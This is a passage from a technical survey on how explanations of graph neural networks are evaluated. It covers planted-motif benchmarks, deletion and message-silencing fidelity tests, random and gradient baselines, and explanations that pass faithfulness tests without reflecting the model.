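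The first of these problems arises in the earlier example, where a model detects one pattern and predicts the other class by default. *DT+GNN* (2022) reports this behavior in a trained network. DT+GNN is a GNN built from decision trees, so a person can read the rules it has learned. On graphs that contain either a house or a cycle, it learned rules only for detecting houses and classified cycles as "not houses". An explainer that doesn't highlight the cycle is correct about this model but gets a lower score.

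DT+GNN also solved a version of Tree-Cycles without using whole cycles. It first finds nodes of degree 2 and then checks whether a node has such neighbours. This works because nearly all nodes in a binary tree have degree 1 or 3. The edges on the far side of the cycle are part of the planted answer but play no role in the prediction. A faithful mask would give them low weights, so comparing it with the planted answer would make it look biased against distant edges.

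On BA-Shapes, the house is sometimes hardly more informative than no edges at all. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* measured the entropy of a GCN's predictions for nodes at the top of the house. The average was 1.21 when the network received only the house and 1.25 when it received only the target node. If the house reduces uncertainty so little, leaving out its edges is weak evidence against an explainer.

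### Scores computed from the graph alone

Faber and colleagues named two trivial rules that might find the planted answer without using the trained model. One picks the target's nearest neighbours. The other, personalised PageRank, scores nodes by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps jumping back to the target. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that for some existing datasets even a random node or edge can recover the answer.

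Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023) tested such a rule in *Distill n' Explain*, scoring node $j$ for target $i$ by the entry $(\hat A^3)_{ij}$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix from the previous section. The table shows the percentage of planted nodes that each method found when explaining a GCN. BA-Grids and BA-Bottle are further datasets of the same kind.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Rule from the graph alone |
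|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 77.5 | 95.0 | 99.9 |
| BA-Community | 64.7 | 70.6 | 98.1 |
| BA-Grids | 89.2 | 86.2 | 99.9 |
| BA-Bottle | 73.3 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 77.2 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| Tree-Grid | 71.1 | 76.7 | 90.4 |

The rule beat both mask methods on every dataset. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mask methods, because Pereira and colleagues had to turn edge weights into node scores by averaging over each node's edges. But *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports another study in which simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat the more sophisticated explainers on the original synthetic datasets.

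These results don't prove that closeness alone is enough, because the rule also uses degree. With $P_{ij}$ for the probability that a three-step random walk from $i$, which may also stay where it is, ends at $j$, and $\tilde d$ for the degree plus one,

$$(\hat A^3)_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde d_i}{\tilde d_j}}\;P_{ij}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{\tilde d_j}$ lowers the scores of hubs. Suppose the target is a bottom corner of a house, and this corner links the house to a hub with 20 edges. If the hub's other neighbours have five edges each and no links among themselves, the five house nodes score between 0.10 and 0.16, the hub scores 0.04, and its other neighbours score less than 0.01. The rule finds exactly the house, even though the top of the roof is two hops from the target and the hub is only one. Counting hops would rank the hub above the top of the roof, and so would $P_{ij}$ alone, though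 only slightly.

Pereira and colleagues found that degree separates motif nodes from base nodes almost completely in the datasets with a Barabási–Albert base, but that their degrees overlap considerably in the tree datasets. The rule therefore has to depend more on closeness in the trees, where it still found 95.9% and 90.4% of the planted nodes. So a preference for near edges probably raises scores on all these benchmarks, and a preference for low-degree nodes probably raises them further where the base graph has hubs.

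A high score is therefore no evidence that an explainer is free of structural bias. GNNExplainer's lower scores don't rule out bias either, since it could somewhat favor near edges and also make other mistakes. To distinguish edge importance from structural bias, a benchmark needs irrelevant edges at the same distance as the relevant ones and with endpoints of the same degrees.

Planting larger answers does not by itself solve this problem. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* found that current explainers fail when the planted answer is large. These failures could come from a distance bias, because a large answer usually extends further from the target, but they could equally come from a preference for small explanations. Tortorella (2025) argues that generated datasets are too easy and lead researchers to overestimate explainers. The paper proposes building planted answers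 from real graph-classification tasks, using an algorithm that repeatedly relabels each node according to the labels around it.

### Evidence for and against a class

To avoid these problems, Faber and colleagues designed three tasks called Infection, Community and Negative Evidence. According to a table in *GraphFramEx* (2022), they tested saliency (plain gradients), occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which fits a simpler probabilistic model to the GNN's behaviour. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that the two methods made for graphs did poorly, that the gradient methods had mixed results, and that no method mastered all three tasks.

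He and colleagues later repeated two of the experiments. In Negative Evidence, each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which ten are red, ten are blue and the rest are grey. The network has to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. He and colleagues used one linear layer that sums its messages and has no constant term, so the network can't default to one class. It classified every test node correctly. Distance and degree can't affect the edge gradients here, because every edge that matters touches the target and the network doesn't normalise by degree.

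Suppose a node has five red, three blue and twelve grey neighbours. The gradient of the score for "red" is positive for the five red edges, negative for the three blue ones and close to zero for the grey ones. Raw gradients therefore recover all eight edges that decide the comparison between red and blue, with the correct signs. GNNExplainer keeps the five red edges and drops the other fifteen, as the sign rule predicts. Across the test nodes, its masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with Positive Gradients. This strongly supports the rule, since a mask with equal weights on all edges would reach only 0.5 in the example.

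The red edges alone are enough to reproduce the prediction, but dropping the blue edges is an error if importance means effect on the output. A second run with the opposite class as the target corrected this error here. That run kept the blue edges instead, and subtracting its mask from the first run's mask gave a result with a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients.

With three colours, GNNExplainer again matched Positive Gradients at 0.998, but the raw gradients also failed to show the counter-evidence. A network with a separate score for each class can learn that red neighbours raise the "red" score without learning that blue neighbours lower it. Blue neighbours then count against "red" only by raising the "blue" score. The gradient of the difference between the two scores would show this effect.

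Negative Evidence also has trivial answers. Pereira and colleagues applied their rule to it, with two steps instead of three, and got 99.6%, compared with 93.0% on Community. The rule ignores colour, so this score can reflect only how well position identifies the coloured nodes. It can't show that a method distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it, which is what the task is meant to test.

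### Finding a path to an infected node

The Infection task is more useful for studying distance. The model predicts how far each node is from the nearest of 50 infected nodes in a graph of 1,000 nodes, which have an average of four incoming arcs each. Distances of five or more steps form a single class. The arcs known in advance to be important are those on the shortest directed path from an infected node to the target. If there is only one shortest path, all its arcs matter equally, because removing any of them increases the distance.

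With these numbers, about three quarters of the healthy nodes are two or three steps from the nearest infected node. The network of He and colleagues has four layers, so a typical computation graph contains around 330 arcs, of which an explainer has to find two or three. Most arcs next to the target are irrelevant, so an explainer biased toward nearby arcs would pick some of the irrelevant ones and miss the far end of the path.

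GNNExplainer's average similarity to Positive Gradients was 0.847 on this task. The sign rule is still a fair approximation in a network with several nonlinear layers, but clearly a worse one than in Negative Evidence. This similarity score compares two explainers with each other, so a high value doesn't mean that the mask contains the path, since both could give high scores to many arcs off the path.

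In the same experiment, He and colleagues also used the gradients in each layer to search for the single most relevant path through the network. For nodes with only one shortest path, this search found the planted path in 99.07% of cases, compared with 91.12% for an older method that approximates the same calculation. This trained network therefore uses arcs several hops away, and its gradients contain enough information to find them. A mask that dropped the far end of the path would be wrong about both the model and the planted answer, whereas a mask that drops the far side of a cycle that DT+GNN does not use is wrong only about the planted answer.

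### Hindsight bias

Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a test to measure a different error, hindsight bias. A network must determine whether a star-shaped graph has more edges of one colour than of another. Its predictions were all correct, which requires counting all the edges of both colours, so these are the correct edges to select. The table gives precision, the percentage of selected edges that are correct, and recall, the percentage of correct edges that the method selected.

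| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| GraphMask, shared network | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 |

GNNExplainer's low recall reflects the tiny solutions described earlier, where a single edge is enough to reproduce a "yes" and an empty graph is enough for a "no". Erasure search, which looks directly for the largest set of edges that can be removed without changing the prediction, also finds these tiny solutions. It doesn't train a mask by gradient descent, so gradient descent alone can't explain the low recall. The cause is the search for the smallest graph that gives the same answer, after the answer is known.

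The two versions of GraphMask provide the best evidence for this explanation. Both use the same kind of gates and the same objective, but recall rises from 26.2% to 100% when a shared network sets the gates for all examples.

However, the shared network succeeds partly because it suits the task. Like PGExplainer, it tends to give the same score to edges that look the same, which is exactly right for counting edges of one colour.

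All edges of a star are in equivalent positions, so which one the mask keeps is arbitrary, and hindsight bias in this test is not a structural bias. In other graphs the two are easy to confuse. If a near edge and a far edge carry the same evidence, a mask might keep only the near one because either is enough, which would look like a preference for near edges. Planting redundant evidence at equal distances, as in the star, is a way to measure hindsight bias separately.

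### Ground truth from the model itself

All the tests so far depend on a network having learned the intended rule. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, remove this uncertainty by setting the network's weights by hand. Their network imitates label propagation, a method in which each node takes the majority label of its neighbours. With two classes, nodes start with the vector $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ if their label is known and $(0,0)$ if it is not. The first layer adds up the neighbours' vectors, multiplies the sum by $W$ and applies a ReLU. Later layers do the same after scaling every vector to length 1:

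$$h_v^{(l)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}\frac{h_u^{(l-1)}}{\|h_u^{(l-1)}\|}\,W\Big),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In effect, each neighbour votes for a class and the majority wins. Because of the scaling, each neighbour's vote counts once, however large the majority behind it.

Nerini and colleagues call a set of edges an important subgraph if removing it lowers the probability of the predicted class to 0.5 or less, and removing only part of it does not. An edge is important if it belongs to any such set. This definition handles redundancy well. If a target has five votes for its class and two against, removing one vote doesn't change the predicted class, but removing any three of the five produces a tie, so all five edges count as important.

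For two layers, an arc from a neighbour to the target is provably important if the neighbour votes for the predicted class. An arc into that neighbour is also important if it comes from a node with the same label. The benchmark then checks whether an explainer ranks the important arcs above the others.

The proof does not cover ties. Suppose one neighbour votes for the target's class, and a second neighbour $d$ has no vote because it has one neighbour with each label. Removing the arc that brings the target's class to $d$ makes $d$ vote against that class, so the target's result becomes a tie. This arc is important by the definition, although $d$ did not vote for the predicted class. A ground truth based only on the arcs in the proof would count it as irrelevant.

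Nerini and colleagues tested GNNExplainer, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deconvolution. The last two pass the output backwards through the network. They also tried SubgraphX, which searches for whole subgraphs, but it was much slower and gave worse results. The table shows the average PR-AUC in percent for 100 nodes from each of three citation networks, in which 80% of the nodes started with their true labels. The second number in each cell is the score after a correction that Nerini and colleagues propose.

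| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.1 / 99.5 | 99.5 / 100.0 | 91.3 / 99.7 | 99.4 / 100.0 |
| PubMed | 99.1 / 99.1 | 98.8 / 99.8 | 95.3 / 98.7 | 98.9 / 100.0 |
| OGBN-ArXiv | 95.3 / 95.8 | 92.1 / 96.9 | 65.7 / 96.2 | 97.5 / 99.2 |

GNNExplainer does much better here than on the motif benchmarks. One reason may be that Nerini and colleagues, who saw its results improve with more steps, ran it for 10,000 steps, a hundred times the default in PyTorch Geometric. The task may also be easier. Papers mostly cite papers of their own class, so a large share of the arcs is probably important, and the PR-AUC of a random ranking roughly equals that share. On random graphs with 1,000 nodes and varying density, several explainers did worse as the graphs became denser, while GNNExplainer remained relatively stable. LRP and deconvolution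 declined partly because their scores became too small to distinguish numerically, and scaling down the network's weights helped.

The explainers' most common error was to give high scores to arcs two hops from the target, leading into a neighbour, even when the neighbour's own arc to the target was irrelevant. The proposed correction lowers the score of any arc that can reach the target only through a low-scoring arc. It helped the other three methods considerably but GNNExplainer very little, because GNNExplainer gave high scores to the whole route, including the arc from the neighbour to the target.

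The sign rule suggests how this happens. Suppose a neighbour counts against the predicted class, but one of its own neighbours has that class as its label. Mask training lowers the weights of the arcs that make the neighbour count against the class and keeps the arc that supports it. Once the opposing arcs are weak enough, the neighbour counts in favour of the class, and its arc to the target becomes useful too. The finished mask then contains a route that supports the prediction in the masked graph but not in the original one.

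This error gives too much weight to distant arcs, the opposite of the distance bias that Loveland and Caceres describe. It doesn't rule out that bias, because the published scores combine arcs at one and two hops and do not separate them by degree. Since the network's rule is known exactly, researchers could use the same benchmark to compare errors at each distance and degree, and a version with more layers to test whether errors grow with distance from the target.

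## Tests that remove edges from trained models

Removing edges and rerunning the trained network tests a mask against the model itself, without a planted answer. If a mask has a structural bias by this standard, removing some of its top-scored edges should change the model's output little, or removing some low-scored ones should change it a lot. The result also depends on how the program removes an edge and which other ranking the mask is compared with.

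### Removing the top edges and keeping only them

Let $S$ be the set of top-scored edges in the graph $G$, and $\hat y$ the class that the network predicts on the full graph. The two usual scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+=P(\hat y\mid G)-P(\hat y\mid G\setminus S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^-=P(\hat y\mid G)-P(\hat y\mid S).$$

$\mathrm{Fid}^+$ is deletion fidelity and should be high. $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ measures sufficiency and should be close to 0.

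The same mask can pass one test and fail the other. In the earlier example, two edges each add 8 to the raw score, and the best mask keeps only one. Either keeping just that edge or deleting it lowers the probability by less than 0.001, so the mask is sufficient but has almost no deletion fidelity. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found more generally in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can score well on one faithfulness measure and badly on another.

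Both tests also run the network on graphs unlike those it was trained on, as *GInX-Eval* (2023) points out for edge removal. If the network was trained on whole molecules, its prediction may change because the molecule is broken as well as because evidence is missing. For self-explaining networks, which learn to select a subgraph and predict from it, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) considers the problem particularly severe for deletion, because the encoder is never trained on what remains after the explanation is removed.

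Tests that remove edges from a trained model can hide a structural bias. If a network becomes unstable when a node loses most of its neighbours, a mask that simply ranks the edges nearest that node first gets a high deletion fidelity. GraphMask's baseline vector is meant to avoid this instability.

*GInX-Eval* retrains the network on the graphs with edges deleted. This removes the mismatch between training and test graphs, but a retrained network can learn to use other edges that carry the same information. The test therefore shows whether the deleted edges were replaceable, not whether the original network used them. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the original network and removes random edges from the explanation or from the rest of the graph, instead of removing all of either part.

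### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

None of these tests shows what removal does inside the network. Deleting an edge makes the network recompute degrees and attention, while silencing it blocks only its message. Di Mauro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a node that averages over three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, so that each message has the coefficient 1/3. Silencing the arcs from $a$ and $b$ leaves the coefficient of the message from $c$ at 1/3, but deleting them makes $c$ the only neighbour and triples that coefficient to 1.

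They prove that the two interventions give identical outputs when every layer meets two conditions:

- Adding a message of zero never changes the aggregate.
- An arc's coefficient does not depend on which other arcs exist.

The proof goes layer by layer, and both versions start from the same node features. If their node vectors agree before a layer, they also agree after it, because the surviving arcs carry the same messages with the same coefficients and the silenced arcs add nothing. GINs meet both conditions. GCNs and GATs violate the condition on coefficients, because removing an arc changes degrees and attention shares. Mean aggregation violates the condition on zero messages, because a silenced message still counts in the denominator.

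Di Mauro and colleagues tested how large the gap can get by trying every possible set of edge removals on a small graph with untrained networks. The largest difference in a raw class score was 0 for a GIN, 0.605 for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, a later version of the GAT. For a fourth network, it was 0.410 with a mean and 0 after they replaced the mean with a sum.

The main experiment tests whether this matters for judging explanations. It covers nine graph-classification datasets. Each combination of dataset and architecture has 40 networks, with ten random seeds for each depth from two to five layers. Each network made predictions for up to 50 test graphs.

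For every prediction, Di Mauro and colleagues computed integrated gradients twice. In one version the edge weights act before the network computes degrees or attention, which corresponds to structural deletion (S). In the other they act on the finished messages, which corresponds to message silencing (M). They then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the arcs in each ranking, once by deletion and once by silencing, and recorded the drop in the raw score of the predicted class. The area under this curve is the ranking's fidelity. Write $F_{SM}$ for the area of the ranking built for deletion but tested by silencing, and likewise for the other three. The comparison is then

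$$C_S=F_{SS}-F_{MS},\qquad C_M=F_{MM}-F_{SM},\qquad D=C_S+C_M.$$

$C_S$ is the deletion ranking's lead over the silencing ranking when the test deletes arcs, and $C_M$ is the silencing ranking's lead over the deletion ranking when the test silences them. If $D$ is not zero, how the two rankings compare depends on whether the test deletes or silences arcs.

The networks trained on the Tox21 dataset had learned too little to be worth explaining, so 11 combinations with GCNs or GATv2 remained. $D$ was reliably positive in 10 of them, and in nine each ranking did best on the test it was built for. For GCNs on BA-MultiShapes, a dataset of planted shapes, the margins were 1.49 and 1.63. In the nine GIN combinations, which served as controls, the two tests agreed to within $10^{-5}$, about the computer's rounding error.

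The exception was BA-2motifs with GCNs, where $D$ went from $+0.43$ with two layers to $-0.92$ with four. But when Di Mauro and colleagues summed the scores of an edge's two arcs and removed both, $D$ was positive in all 11 combinations. Removing only one arc from an undirected edge still lets messages pass in the opposite direction, so removing both is closer to what most users mean by removing an edge.

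In Synth-Dist, one of the nine datasets, each graph contains two identical five-node houses in a Barabási–Albert graph, and the label is whether the path between them is shorter or longer than a threshold. Both classes have two houses, so the network can't infer the label from the number of nodes. It has to combine information along the path, and the mean accuracy of GINs rises from 0.62 with two layers to 1.00 with five. The ground truth is both houses and the shortest path between them.

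For GCNs on this task, $C_S$ was $-0.112$ and $C_M$ was $1.243$. The ranking built for silencing did better in both tests, though only slightly when the test deleted arcs. Di Mauro and colleagues used Synth-Dist to compare kinds of removal, but it would also suit a test of distance bias. The middle of the path is as much a part of the answer as its ends, so a mask that omits the middle would be wrong for a network that classifies every graph correctly.

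### GNNExplainer's masks under both kinds of removal

PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer multiplies finished messages by the mask, so its scores reflect the effect of silencing edges. Di Mauro and colleagues tested each of its rankings by both deletion and silencing. In seven of the 11 combinations, the same ranking's fidelity clearly differed between the two tests. It was higher under silencing in five and under deletion in two, so no fixed adjustment can correct for the difference. On BA-2motifs, fidelity was higher under silencing when measured on the raw score but lower when measured on the probability.

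They also trained a second set of masks that act before the degrees and attention are computed. Each kind of mask did better than the other in the test meant for it in only four of the 11 combinations, compared with nine for integrated gradients. On BA-MultiShapes, each kind did better in the test meant for the other.

The conflicts between random starts mentioned earlier probably explain part of this. With 100 steps and five starts per graph, the rankings often correlated only weakly. Longer training did not reliably fix this. In a separate pilot, the rankings had not demonstrably settled at any training length up to 1,600 steps. An edge's rank in a single run is therefore weak evidence of anything, including a preference for certain positions. Detecting a structural bias requires averaging over many runs.

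A comparison with SubgraphX, which searches whole subgraphs, is more favourable to GNNExplainer. When both methods were allowed to delete the same number of arcs, deleting GNNExplainer's choice changed the predicted class more often in seven of nine combinations. So the masks do contain information about the model, even though their ranking of edges is unstable.

### Why the kind of removal matters for degree

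The GCN formula implies that deleting and silencing an edge should differ most at nodes with few edges, though Di Mauro and colleagues did not break down their results by degree. Deleting one of a node's $d$ edges lowers its $\tilde d$ from $d+1$ to $d$. This multiplies the coefficient of each remaining neighbour by $\sqrt{(d+1)/d}$ and the coefficient of the node's own vector by $(d+1)/d$, whereas silencing the edge leaves these coefficients unchanged. Deletion therefore increases them by 22% and 50% at a node with two edges, but by only 1% and 2% at a node with 50.

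Testing a PyTorch Geometric mask by deleting edges nearly matches what the mask was trained on at hubs, but at nodes with few edges the test also measures how much the remaining messages grow. The mask may then look systematically wrong about edges at low-degree nodes, even if it correctly reflects the effect of silencing them. Someone could mistake this apparent error for a degree bias.

However, the size of the change in the coefficients doesn't determine the size of the error. Di Mauro and colleagues give an example in which two coefficients each shift by 2 but multiply the messages 1 and $-1$, so the total stays the same. A single shift of 1 on a message of 1 changes the total. A degree pattern is therefore likely but not guaranteed. If the pattern comes from renormalisation, it should disappear when the test is repeated with silencing, and it should never appear in a GIN.

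The right kind of removal depends on the question. A chemist who wants to know what happens if a bond breaks needs deletion, though it may create a molecule that can't exist. Silencing is better for finding out which messages the network used. It leaves the graph intact but can produce internal states that never occurred in training.

### Random edges as a baseline

A mask is of little use if random edges do as well. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, made this comparison with a version of the sufficiency test. They kept the top 25% of edges and measured how far the network's output moved, averaged over a set $\mathcal K$ that contains the target and slightly altered copies of it:

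$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{u'\in\mathcal K}\big\|f(\mathcal G_{u'})-f\big(t(E_u,\mathcal G_{u'})\big)\big\|_2.$$

Here $\mathcal G_{u'}$ is the computation graph of $u'$, $E_u$ is the explanation for the target $u$, and $t$ removes everything outside the explanation. The altered copies have some noise in their features or a few rewired edges. Lower values are better. In the table, MUTAG is a graph-classification task and the rest are node-classification tasks. The top three datasets link bank customers or criminal defendants who have similar records.

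| Dataset | Random edges | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.074 | 0.034 |
| Recidivism | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| Credit defaulter | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Cora | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.112 | 0.023 |
| PubMed | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.094 | 0.010 |
| OGBN-ArXiv | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.338 | 0.586 |
| MUTAG | 0.022 | 0.094 | – | – |

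Agarwal and colleagues write that random edges did best on most datasets, but the scores for random edges and GNNExplainer look nearly tied. The one large gap between them, on MUTAG, is only a little over one standard error. GraphMask beat random edges on both credit datasets, and PGExplainer beat them on OGBN-ArXiv. On Cora and PubMed, the output barely changed for either random edges or GNNExplainer, so the test was unlikely to distinguish them.

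GNNExplainer's ties with the random baseline are still informative. For node classification, Agarwal and colleagues drew the random edges from those that touch the target, so the baseline chose edges by closeness alone, and GNNExplainer did no better. One would expect this result if the useful part of GNNExplainer's ranking were mostly closeness. It would also occur if the target's neighbours were so alike that it made no difference which edges were chosen, which is plausible in a citation network.

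Yuan and colleagues got a more encouraging result in their survey. When selecting 30% or 40% of the graph, most explainers beat a baseline that scored edges at random, and all of them did on graphs made from sentences with positive or negative sentiment. DeepLIFT, which ignores the graph structure, fell below random on BA-Shapes and another dataset with planted shapes.

For node classification, though, random scores over the whole graph are an easy baseline to beat. A random 30% of the edges includes, on average, only 30% of the edges at the target node, whereas a ranking by distance alone would put all of those edges first. An explainer could therefore beat this baseline just by preferring edges near the target. Graph classification has no target node, so the sentiment results are better evidence that the explainers had found something other than closeness. A stricter baseline for node classification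 would draw random edges at the same distance from the target as the selected ones, with end nodes of similar degree.

### Raw gradients and the role of self-loops

Raw gradients are a harder baseline to beat. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, compared them with GNNExplainer on the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. They scored neighbouring nodes instead of edges, using a version of GNNExplainer that masks nodes. They removed neighbours in steps of 10%, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured the share of targets that kept their predicted class and the average absolute change in that class's probability. The table gives the area under the curve for each measure, for a two-layer GCN on Cora. "Saliency" is the absolute value of the gradient with respect to a neighbour's features.

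| Removal order and measure | Better if | Saliency | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first, class kept | low | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Least important first, class kept | high | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Most important first, change in probability | high | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Least important first, change in probability | low | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Llorente and colleagues conclude that GNNExplainer is better when neighbours are important enough to change the class, and that gradients are better in general. Their results support only part of this. With self-loops, GNNExplainer did at least as well as saliency on the first three measures, for both GCNs and GATs on all three datasets. The gradients did better only on the last measure, but they did so in every case.

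The sign rule from the theory of mask training would explain this split. GNNExplainer gives low scores to neighbours that count against the predicted class, so the program removes them early when it starts with the lowest-scored neighbours. Removing them makes the prediction more confident, which changes the probability but not the class. An absolute gradient ranks these opposing neighbours high, which avoids that change. But when the program starts with the highest-ranked neighbours, it removes the opposing ones early, which delays a change of class. Llorente and colleagues suggest instead that mask training gets stuck in poor solutions when no neighbour has much effect.

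Self-loops limit how much these tests can measure. In GCNs with self-loops, 73% of Cora's test nodes kept their predicted class after all their neighbours were removed, because the target's own features were enough. Without self-loops, the share fell to 17%. A test that counts class changes in GCNs with self-loops can therefore evaluate the edge ranking on only about a quarter of the nodes.

The gradients then missed many neighbours. Removing every neighbour with a nonzero saliency score left 61% of the predictions unchanged, compared with 17% when all neighbours were removed. GNNExplainer's node masks had the same gap. PGExplainer's had none, although its ranking was otherwise poor.

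Scores based on node features can miss neighbours of degree 1 because of how messages travel through the network. In a two-layer network without self-loops, if a neighbour $j$ has only one edge, to the target $i$, then $j$'s features can only reach nodes two hops from $j$ or return to $j$. They never reach $i$, so their gradient is exactly zero. Removing $j$ can still change the prediction, because $i$ sends its own vector to $j$ in the first layer and gets it back in the second. The returning message crosses the edge between them, so the gradient with respect to that edge's weight is generally nonzero, and edge masks need not have the same blind spot.

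### Signed gradients in the 2026 benchmark

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, did test edge scores, for eight explainers on two-layer GCNs and GATs. Their measure of faithfulness, edge pertinence, compares an explainer's deletion order with random orders. Let $C_{\text{del}}(k)$ be the network's output after deleting the top $k$ edges and $C_{\text{rand}}(k)$ the output after deleting $k$ random ones. The program deletes edges until the prediction changes, or until it has deleted 100. If this takes $K$ deletions, pertinence is the average over many random orders of

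$$p=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb 1\big[C_{\text{del}}(k)<C_{\text{rand}}(k)\big].$$

Random scores would get a value of 0.5 if there were no ties. Ties count as failures, so a value slightly below 0.5 doesn't mean that a ranking is worse than random.

| Task | GNNExplainer | GraphMask | Saliency | Input × Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
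| Node regression | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edge classification | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Edge regression | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by the value of the input. An unmasked edge has a weight of 1, so here the method gives the raw edge gradient with its sign. Ranking edges for deletion requires both the sign and the size of the gradient. Saliency normally discards the sign, which probably explains most of its deficit. GNNExplainer's training follows the signs but loses most of the information about size.

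Nerini and colleagues give a different reason, that GNNExplainer has no access to the inside of the model and relies on random perturbations. This is incorrect, because GNNExplainer trains its mask on gradients that pass through the whole network. Another possible cause is that the benchmark required edge and feature scores from every explainer. A feature mask trained at the same time can help preserve the prediction and leave the edge mask with less to learn. GNNExplainer's feature scores were good in node classification, with a pertinence of 0.90.

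The difference is also smaller in practice than it looks in the table. In node classification, the program had to delete an average of 42.8 edges to change a prediction when it followed GNNExplainer and 38.4 when it followed Input × Gradient.

The benchmark's high stability scores for GNNExplainer don't necessarily contradict Di Mauro and colleagues, because its measure hardly responds to the order of the edges when all the weights are similar. Repeated runs got an edge stability between 0.96 and 0.99, where 1 means identical explanations. The measure scales both masks to length 1 and computes one minus half the distance between them. On a graph of Cora's size, PyTorch Geometric's random start gives the weights a spread of about 0.007 around 0.5, so two untrained masks would have a stability of 0.99 although their rankings are unrelated.

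### Explanations that pass without explaining anything

All these tests rely on the assumption that an explanation unrelated to the model's reasoning will fail them. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso et al., 2026) shows that this assumption can be wrong for self-explaining networks. In such a network, an extractor $e$ selects a subgraph $R=e(G)$, and a classifier $g$ uses it to make the prediction $g(R)$. Because $g$ receives only $R$, it seems that $R$ must contain the reason for the prediction.

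Their counterexample uses graphs of red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one isolated green node and one isolated violet node, which carry no information about the label. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes itself, then selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones and the violet node otherwise. The classifier predicts the label from that node's colour alone, so the network is always right even though the node given as its explanation is irrelevant to the task.

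Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way, provided that every graph contains a suitable node for each class and the extractor makes clear-cut selections. They then trained such networks deliberately by adding a loss term that rewards the extractor for selecting irrelevant nodes they had chosen in advance. Accuracy fell only slightly, for example from 80.6% to 79.6% for a design called GSAT on the molecules of MUTAG.

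Because these explanations are wrong by construction, a good faithfulness measure should reject them. The table shows the percentage that each measure rejected for GSAT. MNISTsp contains images of handwritten digits converted into graphs. For SST2P, Azzolin and colleagues added an isolated comma and full stop to sentences. "Random removal" deletes random edges outside the explanation.

| Dataset | Deletion | Keep only the explanation | Random removal | EST |
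|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 15 | 12 | 11 | 49 |
| MNISTsp | 38 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 5 | 21 | 70 | 94 |
| SST2P | 19 | 51 | 14 | 62 |

Deletion does badly because the classifier depends on the selected green node, so removing it changes the output and makes the node look necessary. Keeping only the green node also fails, because the graph then has no red or blue nodes, zero counts as "at least as many" as zero, and the extractor selects green again. Random edge removal can't change the number of coloured nodes, but it detected nearly every case on MNISTsp, where the irrelevant nodes were background pixels. How well a measure works therefore depends heavily on the data.

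The measure that Azzolin and colleagues propose, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the explanation and tries many different ways of restoring parts of the rest:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\,g(e(G'))\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. In the colour example, a trial that restores mostly red nodes to a graph with a blue majority makes the extractor switch from violet to green, and this exposes the explanation. The price is that some trial graphs look nothing like the training data, so EST can also reject a faithful explanation.

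GNNExplainer works on a network that is already trained and can't learn to use a code in the mask, so this failure does not occur. The measures still have the same weakness, because researchers also use deletion and keep-only tests for edge masks, and each test can detect only the errors exposed by the kind of change it makes.

Such explanations also arise without an attack. SMGNN, a normally trained network of another design, classified 86.8% of the digits correctly but often highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On the same data, GSAT selected the digit itself, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. On the sentences, GSAT returned the entire graph as its explanation. EST rejected none of these explanations because it can't detect irrelevant parts in an explanation that also contains the relevant ones. For the same reason, EST would also accept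 an edge mask that adds irrelevant edges near the target to a correct explanation.

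## Tests that edit a network according to edge scores

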